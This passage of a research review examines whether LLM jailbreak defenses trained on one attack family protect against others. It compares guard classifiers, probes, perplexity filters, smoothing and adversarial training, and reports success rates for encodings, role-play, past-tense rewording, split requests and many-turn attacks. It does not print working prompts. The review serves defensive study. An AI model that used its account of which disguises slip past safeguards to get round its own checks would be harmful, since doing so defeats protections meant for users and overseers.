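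Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, examined how three attacks change the internal features of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones, which gives a direction in the space of activations. Measured at the last token of the request, this direction tracks whether the model registers the request as harmful. Measured just after the request, it tracks whether the model is heading toward a refusal. Plainly worded harmful requests activated both signals. Successful jailbreaks did not:

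| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| Automated rewording | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| Code obfuscation | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

A probe that read only the harm signal in the prompt would probably catch the persona attack but would be unlikely to catch the others. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) summarizes earlier work which found that optimized suffixes also suppress the refusal signal. But Chua and colleagues tested only one attack of each kind, and others of the same kind may behave differently. The rewording attack also succeeded while the refusal signal was active, so the harm and refusal signals can't fully explain why jailbreaks work.

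Probes trained on some attacks and tested on others give more direct evidence. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five small open models. They trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed from the model's activations on the prompt. On new examples of known methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least about 70% for the other two. The researchers then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Accuracy on the held-out method often fell below chance, and the averages were typically under 70%. The probes transferred better on a Mistral model with little safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features. However, a probe that only has to recognize harmful requests, rather than predict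 whether a jailbreak will work, might transfer better.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) provides some evidence that different jailbreaks share a feature. It reports a single direction, computed from one dataset, in the representations of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads both images and text. Successful jailbreaks of several kinds lay further along this direction on average than harmful requests that the model refused, and harmless inputs stayed near zero. A difference in averages is weaker evidence than accuracy on a held-out attack family, and one of the attacks has the same origin as the dataset. Together, these studies make partial transfer more likely than full transfer or none.

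### Why refusal training misses some families

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks get past refusal training.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way. Role-play, claims of an educational purpose and instructions about how to phrase the answer should therefore work as attacks. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model won't fix the problem, because the trade-off between these goals is part of the training objective.

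The other explanation is mismatched generalization. A model learns from a far wider range of text in its general training than in its refusal training, so it can understand requests in forms that it never learned to refuse. If this is right, attacks should work when they use encodings, less common languages, unusual output formats or substitutes for sensitive words. An encoding attack should also start to work only once the model can read the encoding. Wei and colleagues found this pattern on 32 harmful requests. One encoding attack succeeded on 3% of them against GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't understand the encoded text, and on 34% against the more capable GPT-4.

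Some families of attack don't fit neatly into one category. An optimized suffix pushes the model toward a compliant opening, which is a case of competing objectives, but an unreadable suffix is also unlike anything in ordinary refusal training. Wei and colleagues left many-turn conversations as an open question.

Mismatched generalization closely resembles the image problem, in which a model learns to resist a narrow set of changes and is then attacked with different ones. Competing objectives have no real counterpart in image classification, because a classifier has only one objective. Image research therefore provides little evidence about how well a defense against encodings would work against role-play.

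The tests on Anthropic's Claude v1.3 are an early example of narrow protection. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed, including one that succeeded on 75% of requests against GPT-4. Claude also refused a harmless request framed as the same kind of role-play, so it may have learned to recognize the role-play rather than the harm. But an encoding attack succeeded on 38% of requests, the best combination of techniques succeeded on 84%, and at least one of the 28 attacks worked for every request. Nobody tested the same model without the role-play training, so we can't tell from these results whether the training helped slightly against other kinds of attack or not at all.

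Li, Sovrano and colleagues tested mismatched generalization under more controlled conditions in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026). They invented simple encodings that preserve meaning but look unlike ordinary text. Models can't read these encodings at first, so the researchers taught them to, either by further training or with examples in the prompt. They then compared the models' usefulness on ordinary questions with their rate of harmful answers, in both plain and encoded form.

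The models' abilities carried over to encoded text much better than their refusals of harmful requests did. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, after further training, stayed within ten percentage points of its plain-text scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 13.3% to 74.3%. With examples in the prompt instead of further training, the rate rose from 2.3% to 43.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 0% to 12.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

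The GPT-4.1 mini figure exaggerates the effect because the training data included some encoded harmful examples. In a version of the experiment that trained Llama-3-8B on harmless encoded text alone, the model gave harmful answers to 1.7% of plain requests and 40.3% of encoded ones. If the extra training had weakened refusals in general, it would have raised both rates, so general weakening can't explain a gap this large. The result supports mismatched generalization, at least for artificial encodings on models weaker than today's best.

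Neither explanation is settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two together a prominent hypothesis and says that the specific reasons safeguards fail remain poorly understood.

### Differences that make text harder to defend

Text has no agreed measure of distance. Image researchers limit the size of a change because a large one can alter the correct label. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is right. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a harmful output is unacceptable whatever the input, so there is no natural limit on the prompts an attacker may try. A developer therefore can't define a set $S$ that covers all reasonable attacks, as perceptual adversarial training was meant to do for images.

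Attack families also overlap, which helps the defender because training on one family may cover part of another. But attackers can combine families. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, the best combination succeeded on 94% of requests against GPT-4, while most of the simple techniques succeeded on fewer than half. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that a model can resist techniques separately but fail when they are combined, because its safety training doesn't cover the mixture. Image attacks can be combined too, as the blends of rotation and noise showed, but text offers many more possibilities. Sixty techniques make 1,770 pairs, not counting combinations of three or more.

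Automated search for attacks is less reliable on text than on images. An image attacker can follow the slope of the loss to a damaging change, and adversarial training depends on doing this with little compute at every step. This is harder with text because it comes in discrete tokens, and because it is hard to write a loss that captures whether an answer is both harmful and useful. Rando and colleagues argue that people still find worse attacks than automated methods do, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) makes the same argument. If so, adversarial training on text uses attacks well short of the worst case, and automated tests make safeguards look stronger than they are. But both papers rely on a comparison from 2024, and attackers can now use far more capable models to write prompts.

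### Differences that make text easier to defend

An image attacker succeeds with any wrong label, but someone seeking harmful help from a language model needs it to understand a disguised request and give a useful answer. A disguise heavy enough to confuse the safeguard may therefore confuse the model too.

Li and colleagues saw this when they corrupted their encoded text. As they deleted more of it, Llama-3-8B's score on encoded math problems fell from 62.0% to 1.3%, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% to 0.7%. Replacing characters had a similar effect. But when they inserted extra characters, the model still gave harmful answers to 36.0% of requests after it could no longer solve any of the math problems. It may have recognized enough of a request to write something harmful without following the details. This advantage for the defender will also shrink as models learn to read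 more heavily disguised text.

The defender also has output classifiers, which can judge an answer regardless of how the attacker disguised the request. Measurements by Chua and colleagues support this, since the harm signal appeared during the answer even when it was missing from the prompt. But an attacker may ask for an encoded answer, and Wei and colleagues warn that a filter less capable than the main model may be unable to decode it. They argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

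For a defender, preventing certain outputs in every context is also a simpler goal than classifying every image correctly. Rando and colleagues consider this argument and reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. No single answer then reveals the attack, so it becomes hard to define which outputs to prevent.

Finally, a company that hosts its own model can update it within days in response to a new attack, whereas the image benchmarks tested fixed classifiers. A large transfer gap is less dangerous if the company can close it quickly. These updates also make research harder, as Rando and colleagues note, because companies often don't report them and outsiders can't tell which version they tested. Developers of open models can't update the copies people have already downloaded.

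### Predictions for language models

If language model safeguards behave like image classifiers, experiments that keep the false refusal rate constant should find the following.

- A safeguard tuned on one family blocks held-out families less often than new examples of its own family, but more often than an undefended system does. Nearly equal protection against several unrelated families would be strong evidence against the analogy. No protection at all would also count against it, because image classifiers did gain something against most new attacks.
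- Intensive training on one family eventually weakens protection against others, as it did for L-infinity changes. If protection keeps rising instead, language models don't overspecialize in the same way.
- The transfer gap is largest for families whose features lie furthest from the attacks in training. The correlation might be weak, given how badly the bound ranked image attacks. If there is none, the interpretation in terms of features is of no practical use.
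- Safeguards that resist two techniques separately do worse when an attacker combines them.

If jailbreaks work through the two mechanisms Wei and colleagues describe, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, protection should transfer better within a mechanism than between mechanisms. Image research can't supply this prediction. For example, training against role-play should help more with other persuasive framings than with encodings. If it helps equally with both, the distinction between the two mechanisms is a poor guide to choosing held-out attack families.

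Output classifiers should also have smaller transfer gaps than input classifiers trained on the same harmful requests, as long as the answers are in plain text. A role-play prompt and a paraphrase look very different, but they should produce similar harmful answers. If output classifiers have equally large gaps, either disguising the request also changes the answer or the classifiers have learned something other than what makes an answer harmful.

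## Do defenses built against one kind of jailbreak fail against others?

Defenses built against one kind of jailbreak mostly do fail against others, though often only partly. Defenses that relied on unusual features of optimized suffixes gave almost no protection against readable attacks. Safeguards trained to refuse or recognize harmful requests lost much, but not all, of their protection when attacks were unfamiliar. The size of the loss is uncertain because few studies deliberately kept an attack family out of training, and some of those changed other things at the same time.

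### Early defenses against suffixes

The perplexity filter misses readable attacks because of how its designers set the threshold. Jain and colleagues set it at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so that none of those requests would trigger the filter. Any jailbreak that reads as smoothly as those requests therefore passes too. They also tried a version that scores short stretches of the prompt separately, to detect gibberish within a long fluent passage. Both versions caught essentially all the suffix prompts, but the second flagged ordinary instructions more often. All the attacks in these tests came from one suffix search method, so the failures on readable attacks emerged only when other researchers tested the filter against them.

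*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proposed smoothing, a defense that makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and runs the model on all of them. If most of the answers are refusals, the user gets a refusal. The defense relies on a weakness of suffixes found by automated search, which tend to work only as exact strings. Changing a few characters usually breaks the suffix, but the model can still read the misspelled request and refuse it.

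A simple calculation shows why this works for suffixes and not for sturdier attacks. Suppose that each altered copy leads to a refusal with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others. With an odd number $N$ of copies, the chance that the vote blocks the attack is

$$P_{\text{block}}=\sum_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

Suppose typos stop an attack on a single copy of the prompt with probability $\alpha$. With eleven copies and $\alpha=0.8$, a majority vote blocks the attack 98.8% of the time. A role-play prompt still makes sense with a few typos, so $\alpha$ may be closer to 0.2, in which case the vote blocks it only 1.2% of the time. Voting can therefore make an attack more reliable when typos rarely stop it on a single copy.

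Robey and colleagues reported suffix success rates below 1% on several models. Wang and colleagues later tested smoothing on Llama-3-8B with 10% of the characters changed. Suffix success fell from 13% to 2%. Success rose slightly for most of the readable attacks:

- from 7.8% to 11.5% for human-written jailbreaks collected online;
- from 2% to 3% for AutoDAN, the search method that produces readable prompts;
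- from 13% to 14% for TAP, in which one model repeatedly rewrites a request until another complies.

These increases are small enough to be noise, except for ActorAttack, a many-turn attack whose success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. Random typos seem unlikely to help an attacker that much, so the cause may be the way the test applied smoothing to conversations. The seven other non-suffix attacks had an average success rate of 25% without smoothing and 26% with it.

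R2D2 ("Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense") changes the model itself. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for jailbreaks and refusals. It is adversarial training with optimized suffixes as the set of allowed changes. Finding a new suffix from scratch at every training step would take far too long, so R2D2 keeps a pool of suffixes and improves a few of them at each step against the current model. For an attacked prompt $x$, the training makes a compliant opening $t$ less likely and a refusal $r$ more likely by minimizing

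$$\ell(x)=-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\big)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x),$$

while further training on ordinary conversations keeps the model useful.

The suffix attack succeeded against the resulting model about 6% of the time, compared with about 61% for TAP and about 48% for PAIR, a simpler method of the same type. But human-written jailbreaks succeeded only about 14% of the time, so the training did protect against some readable attacks.

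R2D2 behaves much like the image classifiers trained on L2 changes, which gained some protection against most new attacks, but much less than against L2 changes. The perplexity filter and smoothing gained nothing against new attacks. One likely reason is that these two defenses act on the prompt's characters, not its meaning, whereas R2D2 trains the model to refuse the harmful request that the suffix is attached to.

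### Refusals that depend on wording

Simple rewording can get past refusal training. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion had a model rephrase harmful requests as questions about the past. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests. With 20 rewording attempts per request, the success rate was 88%. Some of that increase comes from the extra attempts, but a model that refuses nearly every direct request would not fail this often without a serious gap in its refusal training.

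The same past-tense rewording succeeded on nearly every request against R2D2, so training against suffixes had evidently not taught that model to refuse a request whatever its tense. The gap was easy to close once someone knew about it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests paired with refusals, and it learned to refuse them. The model could therefore recognize these requests as harmful, but its earlier training hadn't covered them.

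It is unclear whether current models still make this mistake. The original tests used models from 2024, and developers have had two years to add past-tense examples to their training data. A model that now refuses past-tense requests may have learned to handle only that rewording, so retesting the published attack would reveal little about how it handles others.

Somewhat newer models also resist some kinds of attack better than others. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models, the newest from 2025. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a search-based attack succeeded on 5% of requests, and an attack that mutates existing jailbreak templates succeeded on 1%. ReNeLLM, which presents a harmful request as part of an ordinary task, succeeded on 79.5%. Against OpenAI's o1-mini, the search-based attack succeeded on 0% and ReNeLLM on 68.5%. The developers don't publish their full safety training data,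 so we can't tell from these results which attacks were new to the models. But the results do show that a model can resist the best-known automated attacks and still be vulnerable to others.

A model that refuses both a familiar attack in English and a plain harmful request in another language can also fail when the two are combined. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested two jailbreaks in ten languages in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* One combines instructions about how to answer with an optimized suffix. The figures below are the rates of unsafe responses to 200 harmful requests.

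| Model and language | Plain request (%) | With the jailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, English | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Chinese | 4.0 | 45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Swahili | 6.0 | 47.5 |
| GPT-4o, English | 4.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o, Bengali | 8.0 | 82.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused nearly all plain requests in Chinese and every request that used one jailbreak in English, but the same jailbreak in Chinese succeeded almost half the time. The image results and the theory of mismatched generalization would predict this for combined attacks. Combining attacks doesn't always help, though. The other jailbreak, which rewrites requests as logical formulas, succeeded on 6% of requests in both English and Chinese.

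### Safeguard classifiers and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that safeguard classifiers did much worse on new prompts than on public ones. Young tested ten openly available classifiers on 1,445 prompts. Most came from public datasets: jailbreaks that users posted online in 2022 and 2023, harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, and harmless conversations. The other 145 were new, and more than half of them framed the request as research or business. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall at 85.3%, scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

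The figures are mostly reliable, although the number of prompts listed for each source adds up to 1,545, while the accuracies are consistent with a total of 1,445, of which 935 were harmful and 510 harmless. More seriously, the public score includes about 500 harmless conversations, which might have inflated it. But the published accuracies show that even among harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public ones and somewhere between 29% and 36% of the new ones. The margin of error on the new prompts is about eight percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

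One possible cause is that benchmark prompts leaked into the classifiers' training data. Young considers this plausible because the prompts had been public for a year or more, but acknowledges that it can't be proven. Leakage could have raised the 91.0% on benchmark prompts, but it couldn't have lowered the 33.8% on new prompts, so a classifier that had never seen the benchmark would still have missed most of the new prompts.

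The low score on the new prompts must come from the prompts themselves. Professional framing may be an attack family that the classifiers hadn't learned to handle. Business framing was the hardest category, and the best classifier detected only 25% of those prompts. But the new prompts may not be a held-out family, even though their text was unseen. Claims of an educational or professional purpose have been a known technique since at least 2023, and Young's test doesn't show how many such prompts were in each classifier's training data.

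Some of the new prompts may also be less harmful. One of the printed examples asks which security measures protect against social engineering, which a company's staff might well ask. Young reports that annotators agreed closely on the labels, but that doesn't show that the classifiers' developers would want to block the same prompts. If many of the new prompts are borderline, the 33.8% partly reflects disagreement about which prompts to block.

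Young's design changes the family, the origin of the prompts and possibly the degree of harm at once, which makes these explanations hard to separate. Writing new prompts in the old families would have helped. If Qwen3Guard had caught new role-play jailbreaks as reliably as the published ones, leakage would be an unlikely cause, and the professional framing would be the main one.

Young recommends judging classifiers mainly by how well they generalize, and singles out IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points on the new prompts, from 56.2% to 49.7%. A small drop is a poor reason to choose a classifier, because one that guessed at random would have no drop. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also handled only 65.7% of harmless prompts correctly, so some of its success on the new prompts may come from flagging many prompts whether or not they are harmful. The same may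 be true of Meta's LlamaGuard-3-1B, which scored highest on the new prompts, at 51.0%, but handled only 64.1% of harmless prompts correctly.

In Young's comparison of public and new prompts, seven of the nine classifiers handled at least 88% of harmless prompts correctly. Of these seven, the three with the best public scores also did best on the new prompts, but in reverse order, at 33.8%, 41.5% and 46.9%. The other four scored between 24.1% and 29.7%. Public benchmarks therefore helped identify the top three classifiers but not the best of them, and they greatly overstated how many new prompts a classifier would catch.

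Two of the classifiers sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, a failure that accuracy scores don't show. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Some of those answers contained the harmful material the classifier was supposed to block. Young detected these cases automatically and checked only a sample by hand, so the percentages are approximate.

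### Probes on held-out attacks

Kirch and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because they controlled which attacks they trained their probes on. Probes that predicted jailbreak success well on known attack methods often did worse than chance on held-out ones. An automated judge labeled the 10,800 jailbreak attempts. Each probe took as input the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the model's layers. The researchers tried a linear probe and two kinds of small neural network to see whether a more flexible probe would find a feature that all jailbreaks share.

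None of the three did so consistently. Average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, compared with 50% for guessing. These averages appear to include one score on familiar attacks, so the averages for held-out attacks alone are probably a little lower. More flexible probes weren't reliably better than linear ones.

Some of the worst and best scores, including some below chance, may however reflect how often each attack works. Kirch and colleagues trained the probes on equal numbers of successful and failed attempts, but each held-out test seems to have used all 300 attempts with a single method. The most effective method against Llama-3.2-3B succeeded on only 14% of requests. On that method, a probe that always predicted success would score 14% and one that always predicted failure would score 86%, though neither would have learned anything useful.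 A measure that weights successes and failures equally would give a better estimate of the transfer gap.

The probes may have transferred better on the Mistral model because they had more successful attacks to learn from. Attacks against this model had a median success rate of 26%, compared with 2 to 10% for the others.

### Findings from the systematic reviews

The reviews run many attacks against the same set of defenses, which makes each defense's weaknesses easier to see. Wang and colleagues report how many attack prompts each classifier lets through, regardless of whether the model then complies. Six of their nine attacks start from the same 100 harmful requests, so differences among those six can't come from the topics of the requests.

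| Attack | Prompt Guard (%) | WildGuard, input only (%) | GuardReasoner, input only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffixes | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 42 | 2 | 1 |
| Mutated templates | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TAP | 94 | 6 | 7 |
| Split requests | 94 | 50 | 36 |
| Many turns (X-Teaming) | 100 | 98 | 96 |

Prompt Guard is a small classifier from Meta that detects jailbreaks and prompt injections. It stopped every mutated template but almost none of the TAP prompts, although the underlying requests were the same, so it evidently reacts much more to an attack's form than to its aim. WildGuard and GuardReasoner are larger models that assess whether a request is harmful, and GuardReasoner reasons before deciding. Both stopped a wider range of attacks but still missed many split requests and nearly all the many-turn conversations.

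The many-turn result mixes two causes, because X-Teaming belongs to a family unfamiliar to the classifier and also adjusts its messages in response to what the system does. TAP and the template attack also adjust, but both larger classifiers stopped more than 90% of those attacks, so this sort of adaptation can't be the only reason X-Teaming succeeds.

The reviews also weakly support the prediction that output classifiers transfer better than input classifiers. WildGuard's input version cut the success rate of template attacks from 49% to 0%, but that of split requests only from 10% to 8%. The version that also reads the answer cut these rates to 9% and 6%. Its protection was more even, as predicted, but it was weaker against template attacks, and its advantage on split requests was only two prompts out of 100. Neither version helped against X-Teaming.

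Xu and colleagues scored five defenses by the share of otherwise successful attacks that each one prevents, $(a-a_d)/a$, where $a$ is the attack's success rate without the defense and $a_d$ is its rate with it. On Mistral-7B, Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, prevented 99% of the search-based attack's successes but only 25% of PAIR's. On Llama-3-8B, it prevented all of the search-based attack's successes and none of PAIR's. Wang and colleagues tested the version of Llama Guard that reads only the input and likewise found that it did not reduce the success of TAP, a close relative of PAIR.

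The same classifier can also perform very differently against the same attack when it protects a different model. Llama Guard prevented 90% of a cipher attack's successes on Mistral-7B and 22% on Llama-3-8B. That gap is as large as many of the gaps between attack families, so a comparison that changes both the model and the attack family can't show which one caused the difference.

Hidden State Guard, which reads the model's internal activations, was much more consistent. It prevented at least 96% of successes by 11 of the 13 attacks on both models. The exceptions were a many-turn attack, where it prevented 32% of successes on Mistral and 46% on Llama, and requests in other languages, where it prevented 20% and 49%. This result fits the suggestion that probes for harmful requests transfer better than probes for jailbreak success. But stopping an attack counts as transfer only if the attack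 was missing from the defense's training data, and many of these attacks were well known when its developers built it.

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2024) compared 18 defenses and reached a similar conclusion. The defenses' performance varied significantly with the style of jailbreak, and some couldn't handle new attacks because their developers had used only a narrow range of jailbreaks. Simple baselines were competitive with many state-of-the-art defenses on data unlike their training data. Much of the apparent progress on familiar attacks may therefore not carry over to new ones.

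Most evaluations are too narrow to detect whether a defense built against one kind of jailbreak fails against others. Xu and colleagues criticize many benchmarks for covering few types of attack and few models. They examined 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and counted only 14 that measured how much a defense reduces attack success and only five that measured how it affects performance on harmless tasks.

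### Which comparisons are fair

The table collects the main results. Figures are attack success rates unless it says otherwise.

| Defense | Built on | Tested by | Result on that | Result on other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Optimized suffixes | Wang and colleagues | 62% of prompts pass | 100% of prompts pass, eight attacks |
| SmoothLLM | Optimized suffixes | Wang and colleagues | Falls from 13% to 2% | 25% before, 26% after; seven attacks, without ActorAttack |
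| R2D2 | Optimized suffixes | Mazeika and colleagues | About 6% | About 14% for human-written jailbreaks, 48% for PAIR, 61% for TAP |
| GPT-4o's refusal training | Undisclosed mix of requests | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 1% for direct requests | 88% for past tense, 20 attempts |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Undisclosed mix of prompts | Young | 91.0% accuracy on public prompts | 33.8% accuracy on new prompts |
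| Probes for jailbreak success | Attack methods other than the held-out one | Kirch and colleagues | About 70% to over 80% accuracy | Typically under 70% accuracy, often below chance |

The first three rows are the fairest comparisons. Each compares attacks on the same defended model, scored by the same judge, and the designers are known to have built the defense for suffixes. Because the defense doesn't change within a row, its false refusal rate can't explain the difference. Using the lower suffix figure that Jain and colleagues reported would make the perplexity row much less fair, because that figure comes from a different setup. The smoothing result depends on leaving out ActorAttack. When it is included, the defense looks harmful.

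In the GPT-4o row, the model and the judge are the same in both columns, but the attacker gets more attempts in one. In the probe row, the known attacks include equal numbers of successes and failures, while the held-out ones apparently don't. Young's comparison uses the same classifier but changes nearly everything about the prompts. It is good evidence that public benchmark scores overstate protection, but much weaker evidence about how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar attack families.

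## Does training on more kinds of attack protect against new ones?

Training on more kinds of attack gives some protection against new ones, but much less than training on the new kind itself. Developers can cover as many families of attack as possible in advance, or add each family soon after it appears. Covering families in advance works best when new attacks recombine familiar techniques. Adding them quickly works well once the developer has examples, but someone has to notice the attack first.

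In image research, training on L-infinity and L2 changes together barely improved on training with L2 alone, which is a discouraging precedent for training language models on many kinds of attack. This approach might work better for text if jailbreaks are built from a limited number of reusable parts.

### Are new jailbreaks made from old parts?

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. A skill is a single technique within an attack, such as making a request look like academic work, which both PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo do. If the hypothesis is right, training that covers the known skills already includes most of the techniques that new attacks will use.

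To test it, the researchers collected 32 papers on jailbreaks from November 2022 to November 2024. An automated pipeline examined harmful requests alongside their jailbreak versions and extracted the skills involved, 16,901 in total. Many of these were variations on each other, so the researchers compressed them into a dictionary of about 397 primitives, or basic skills, using sparse dictionary learning. In its standard form, this method represents each item as a list of numbers $x_i$ and looks for a dictionary $D$ and weights $w_i$ that minimize

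$$\sum_i\Big(\|x_i-Dw_i\|_2^2+\lambda\|w_i\|_1\Big).$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions. The second pushes most of the weights to zero, so each skill must combine only a few primitives. Language models then wrote a readable description of each primitive.

The researchers built the dictionary only from attacks published before August 15, 2024, and tested it on later ones. According to the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, reconstructing a skill from a later attack took about five to seven primitives on average. The reconstructions improved as the dictionary covered more attacks, then leveled off. The researchers interpret this as a sign that new attacks are less and less novel.

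Splitting the attacks by date is realistic, because a developer in August 2024 would have had only the attacks published by then. But it is a weaker test than holding out a whole family of attacks, because a role-play attack published in September 2024 counts as new even if the dictionary already contains dozens of role-play skills.

### Training on combinations of skills

Dabas and colleagues used the dictionary to build a defense called Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT). They rewrite harmful requests using several primitives together, such as a demand for program code and a claim of authority, and train the model to resist these combinations instead of published attacks. The 397 primitives make 78,606 pairs and more than 10 million triples, so the training can include only a small sample. The method relies on the model generalizing from that sample to combinations it hasn't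 seen.

The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B. Both gave fewer harmful answers to attacks from after the cutoff. Dabas and colleagues report that the improvement extended to many-turn conversations, a family of attacks that got past nearly all the safeguard classifiers in earlier tests. False refusals remained low, so the models weren't just refusing more of everything. One of the trained models also resisted most attack families better than OpenAI's o4-mini, with a similar false refusal rate, though OpenAI doesn't publish which attacks it trained o4-mini on.

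Covering more skills in training improved protection in a way that adding more data alone did not. Models trained on single skills resisted simple attacks but needed training on combinations of skills to resist complex ones. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a model can resist two techniques separately but fail when an attacker combines them, and it suggests that training can reduce this weakness.

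*Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (Kang, Dabas and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving two of the same researchers, questions whether written descriptions are the best way to define skills. The team fed 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers to a Mistral-7B model and recorded its internal activations. Prompts from different families often produced similar activations, which suggests that the model treats them as variations on the same thing. However, this similarity appears in a two-dimensional projection of activations that have thousands of dimensions, and such a projection can make distant points look close together.

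The researchers then chose small sets of training attacks in two ways, either at random or by picking prompts whose activations were as spread out as possible. They tested the trained models on two sets of about 2,000 attacks:

| Training attacks | WildJailbreak refusals, spread out | WildJailbreak refusals, random | Combined-skill refusals, spread out | Combined-skill refusals, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
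| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 | 540 | 515 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

Choosing a spread-out set of attacks always helped, but by less than two percentage points. Doubling the number of attacks from 50 to 100 helped far more. A larger set also covers more skills, so these results don't show how much of that gain came from variety and how much from quantity. They do suggest that a developer with a few dozen examples should collect more before trying to choose among them carefully.

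### Could the dictionary reveal a new skill?

A truly new skill would be one that no combination of earlier skills can reproduce. New model capabilities are a likely source of such skills. Attacks written in cipher became useful only when models could read ciphers, and attacks that fill a long prompt with examples needed models that accept long prompts. In the formula above, a new skill should leave a large error $x_i-Dw_i$ whatever the weights, so the method could detect one in principle.

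In practice, the descriptions may be too broad. "Hides the request in unusual notation" describes both a simple cipher and a notation nobody has invented yet, but a model trained to refuse requests written in the cipher might not recognize the new notation. If an automated pipeline describes a new attack in familiar terms, the attack will look like one that is already known.

The dictionary may also be flexible enough to approximate almost any skill, since there are about 80 billion ways to choose five primitives from 397, even before considering their weights. A useful control would be to reconstruct techniques unrelated to jailbreaks, such as ways of writing a cover letter. If the dictionary reconstructed those nearly as well, its success with later jailbreaks would mean little.

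Researchers could also test the hypothesis on past attacks by setting the cutoff before anyone had published an attack that fills long prompts with examples, then checking whether the method flags that attack as new. More directly, they could remove every encoding skill from ASCoT's training and measure how often encoded requests succeed. This would show whether protection transfers between families of attacks, which matters more to a developer than whether the descriptions transfer.

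Even a good result would apply only to attacks like those in the 32 papers. Academics read and build on each other's work, so their attacks probably have more skills in common than attacks by people who keep their methods secret do.

### How Rapid Response works

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, start from the assumption that some new attacks will succeed. Instead of trying to anticipate all of them, the developer watches for successful attacks and blocks similar ones quickly. The researchers tested five ways of doing this with a benchmark called RapidResponseBench. The best one worked as follows:

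1. The defender observes one successful jailbreak from each attack strategy.
2. A language model summarizes the strategy and writes similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation.
3. The defender fine-tunes an input classifier, Llama Guard 2, on the observed jailbreaks, the generated ones and ordinary prompts.
4. The defender adjusts the classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate about where it was before.

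The benchmark covers six attack strategies: repeated rewording by another model, requests nested inside ordinary tasks, instructions to add a warning instead of refusing, long prompts filled with examples, many-turn conversations, and ciphers. Averaged over three target models, the updated classifier cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for new examples of these strategies and more than 15 for unseen variants. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, probably in part because the classifier had trained on prompts from the same collection.

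Attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average when the classifier trained without the generated jailbreaks, and about 1.3% of the time when it trained on all of them. Filters that a language model wrote automatically to search for text patterns also reduced the success of familiar strategies by a factor of more than 15, but they did noticeably worse on variants.

The variants that Peng and colleagues call "out of distribution" all belong to strategies the classifier was trained on, so they don't test whether it stops new families of attack. For example, the cipher variant uses a different code, and the variant of the long-prompt attack contains more examples. Some of the changes also appeared elsewhere in the training. The rewording variant adds misspellings, translated words and random characters, all of which are in the ordinary version of the nested-task attack.

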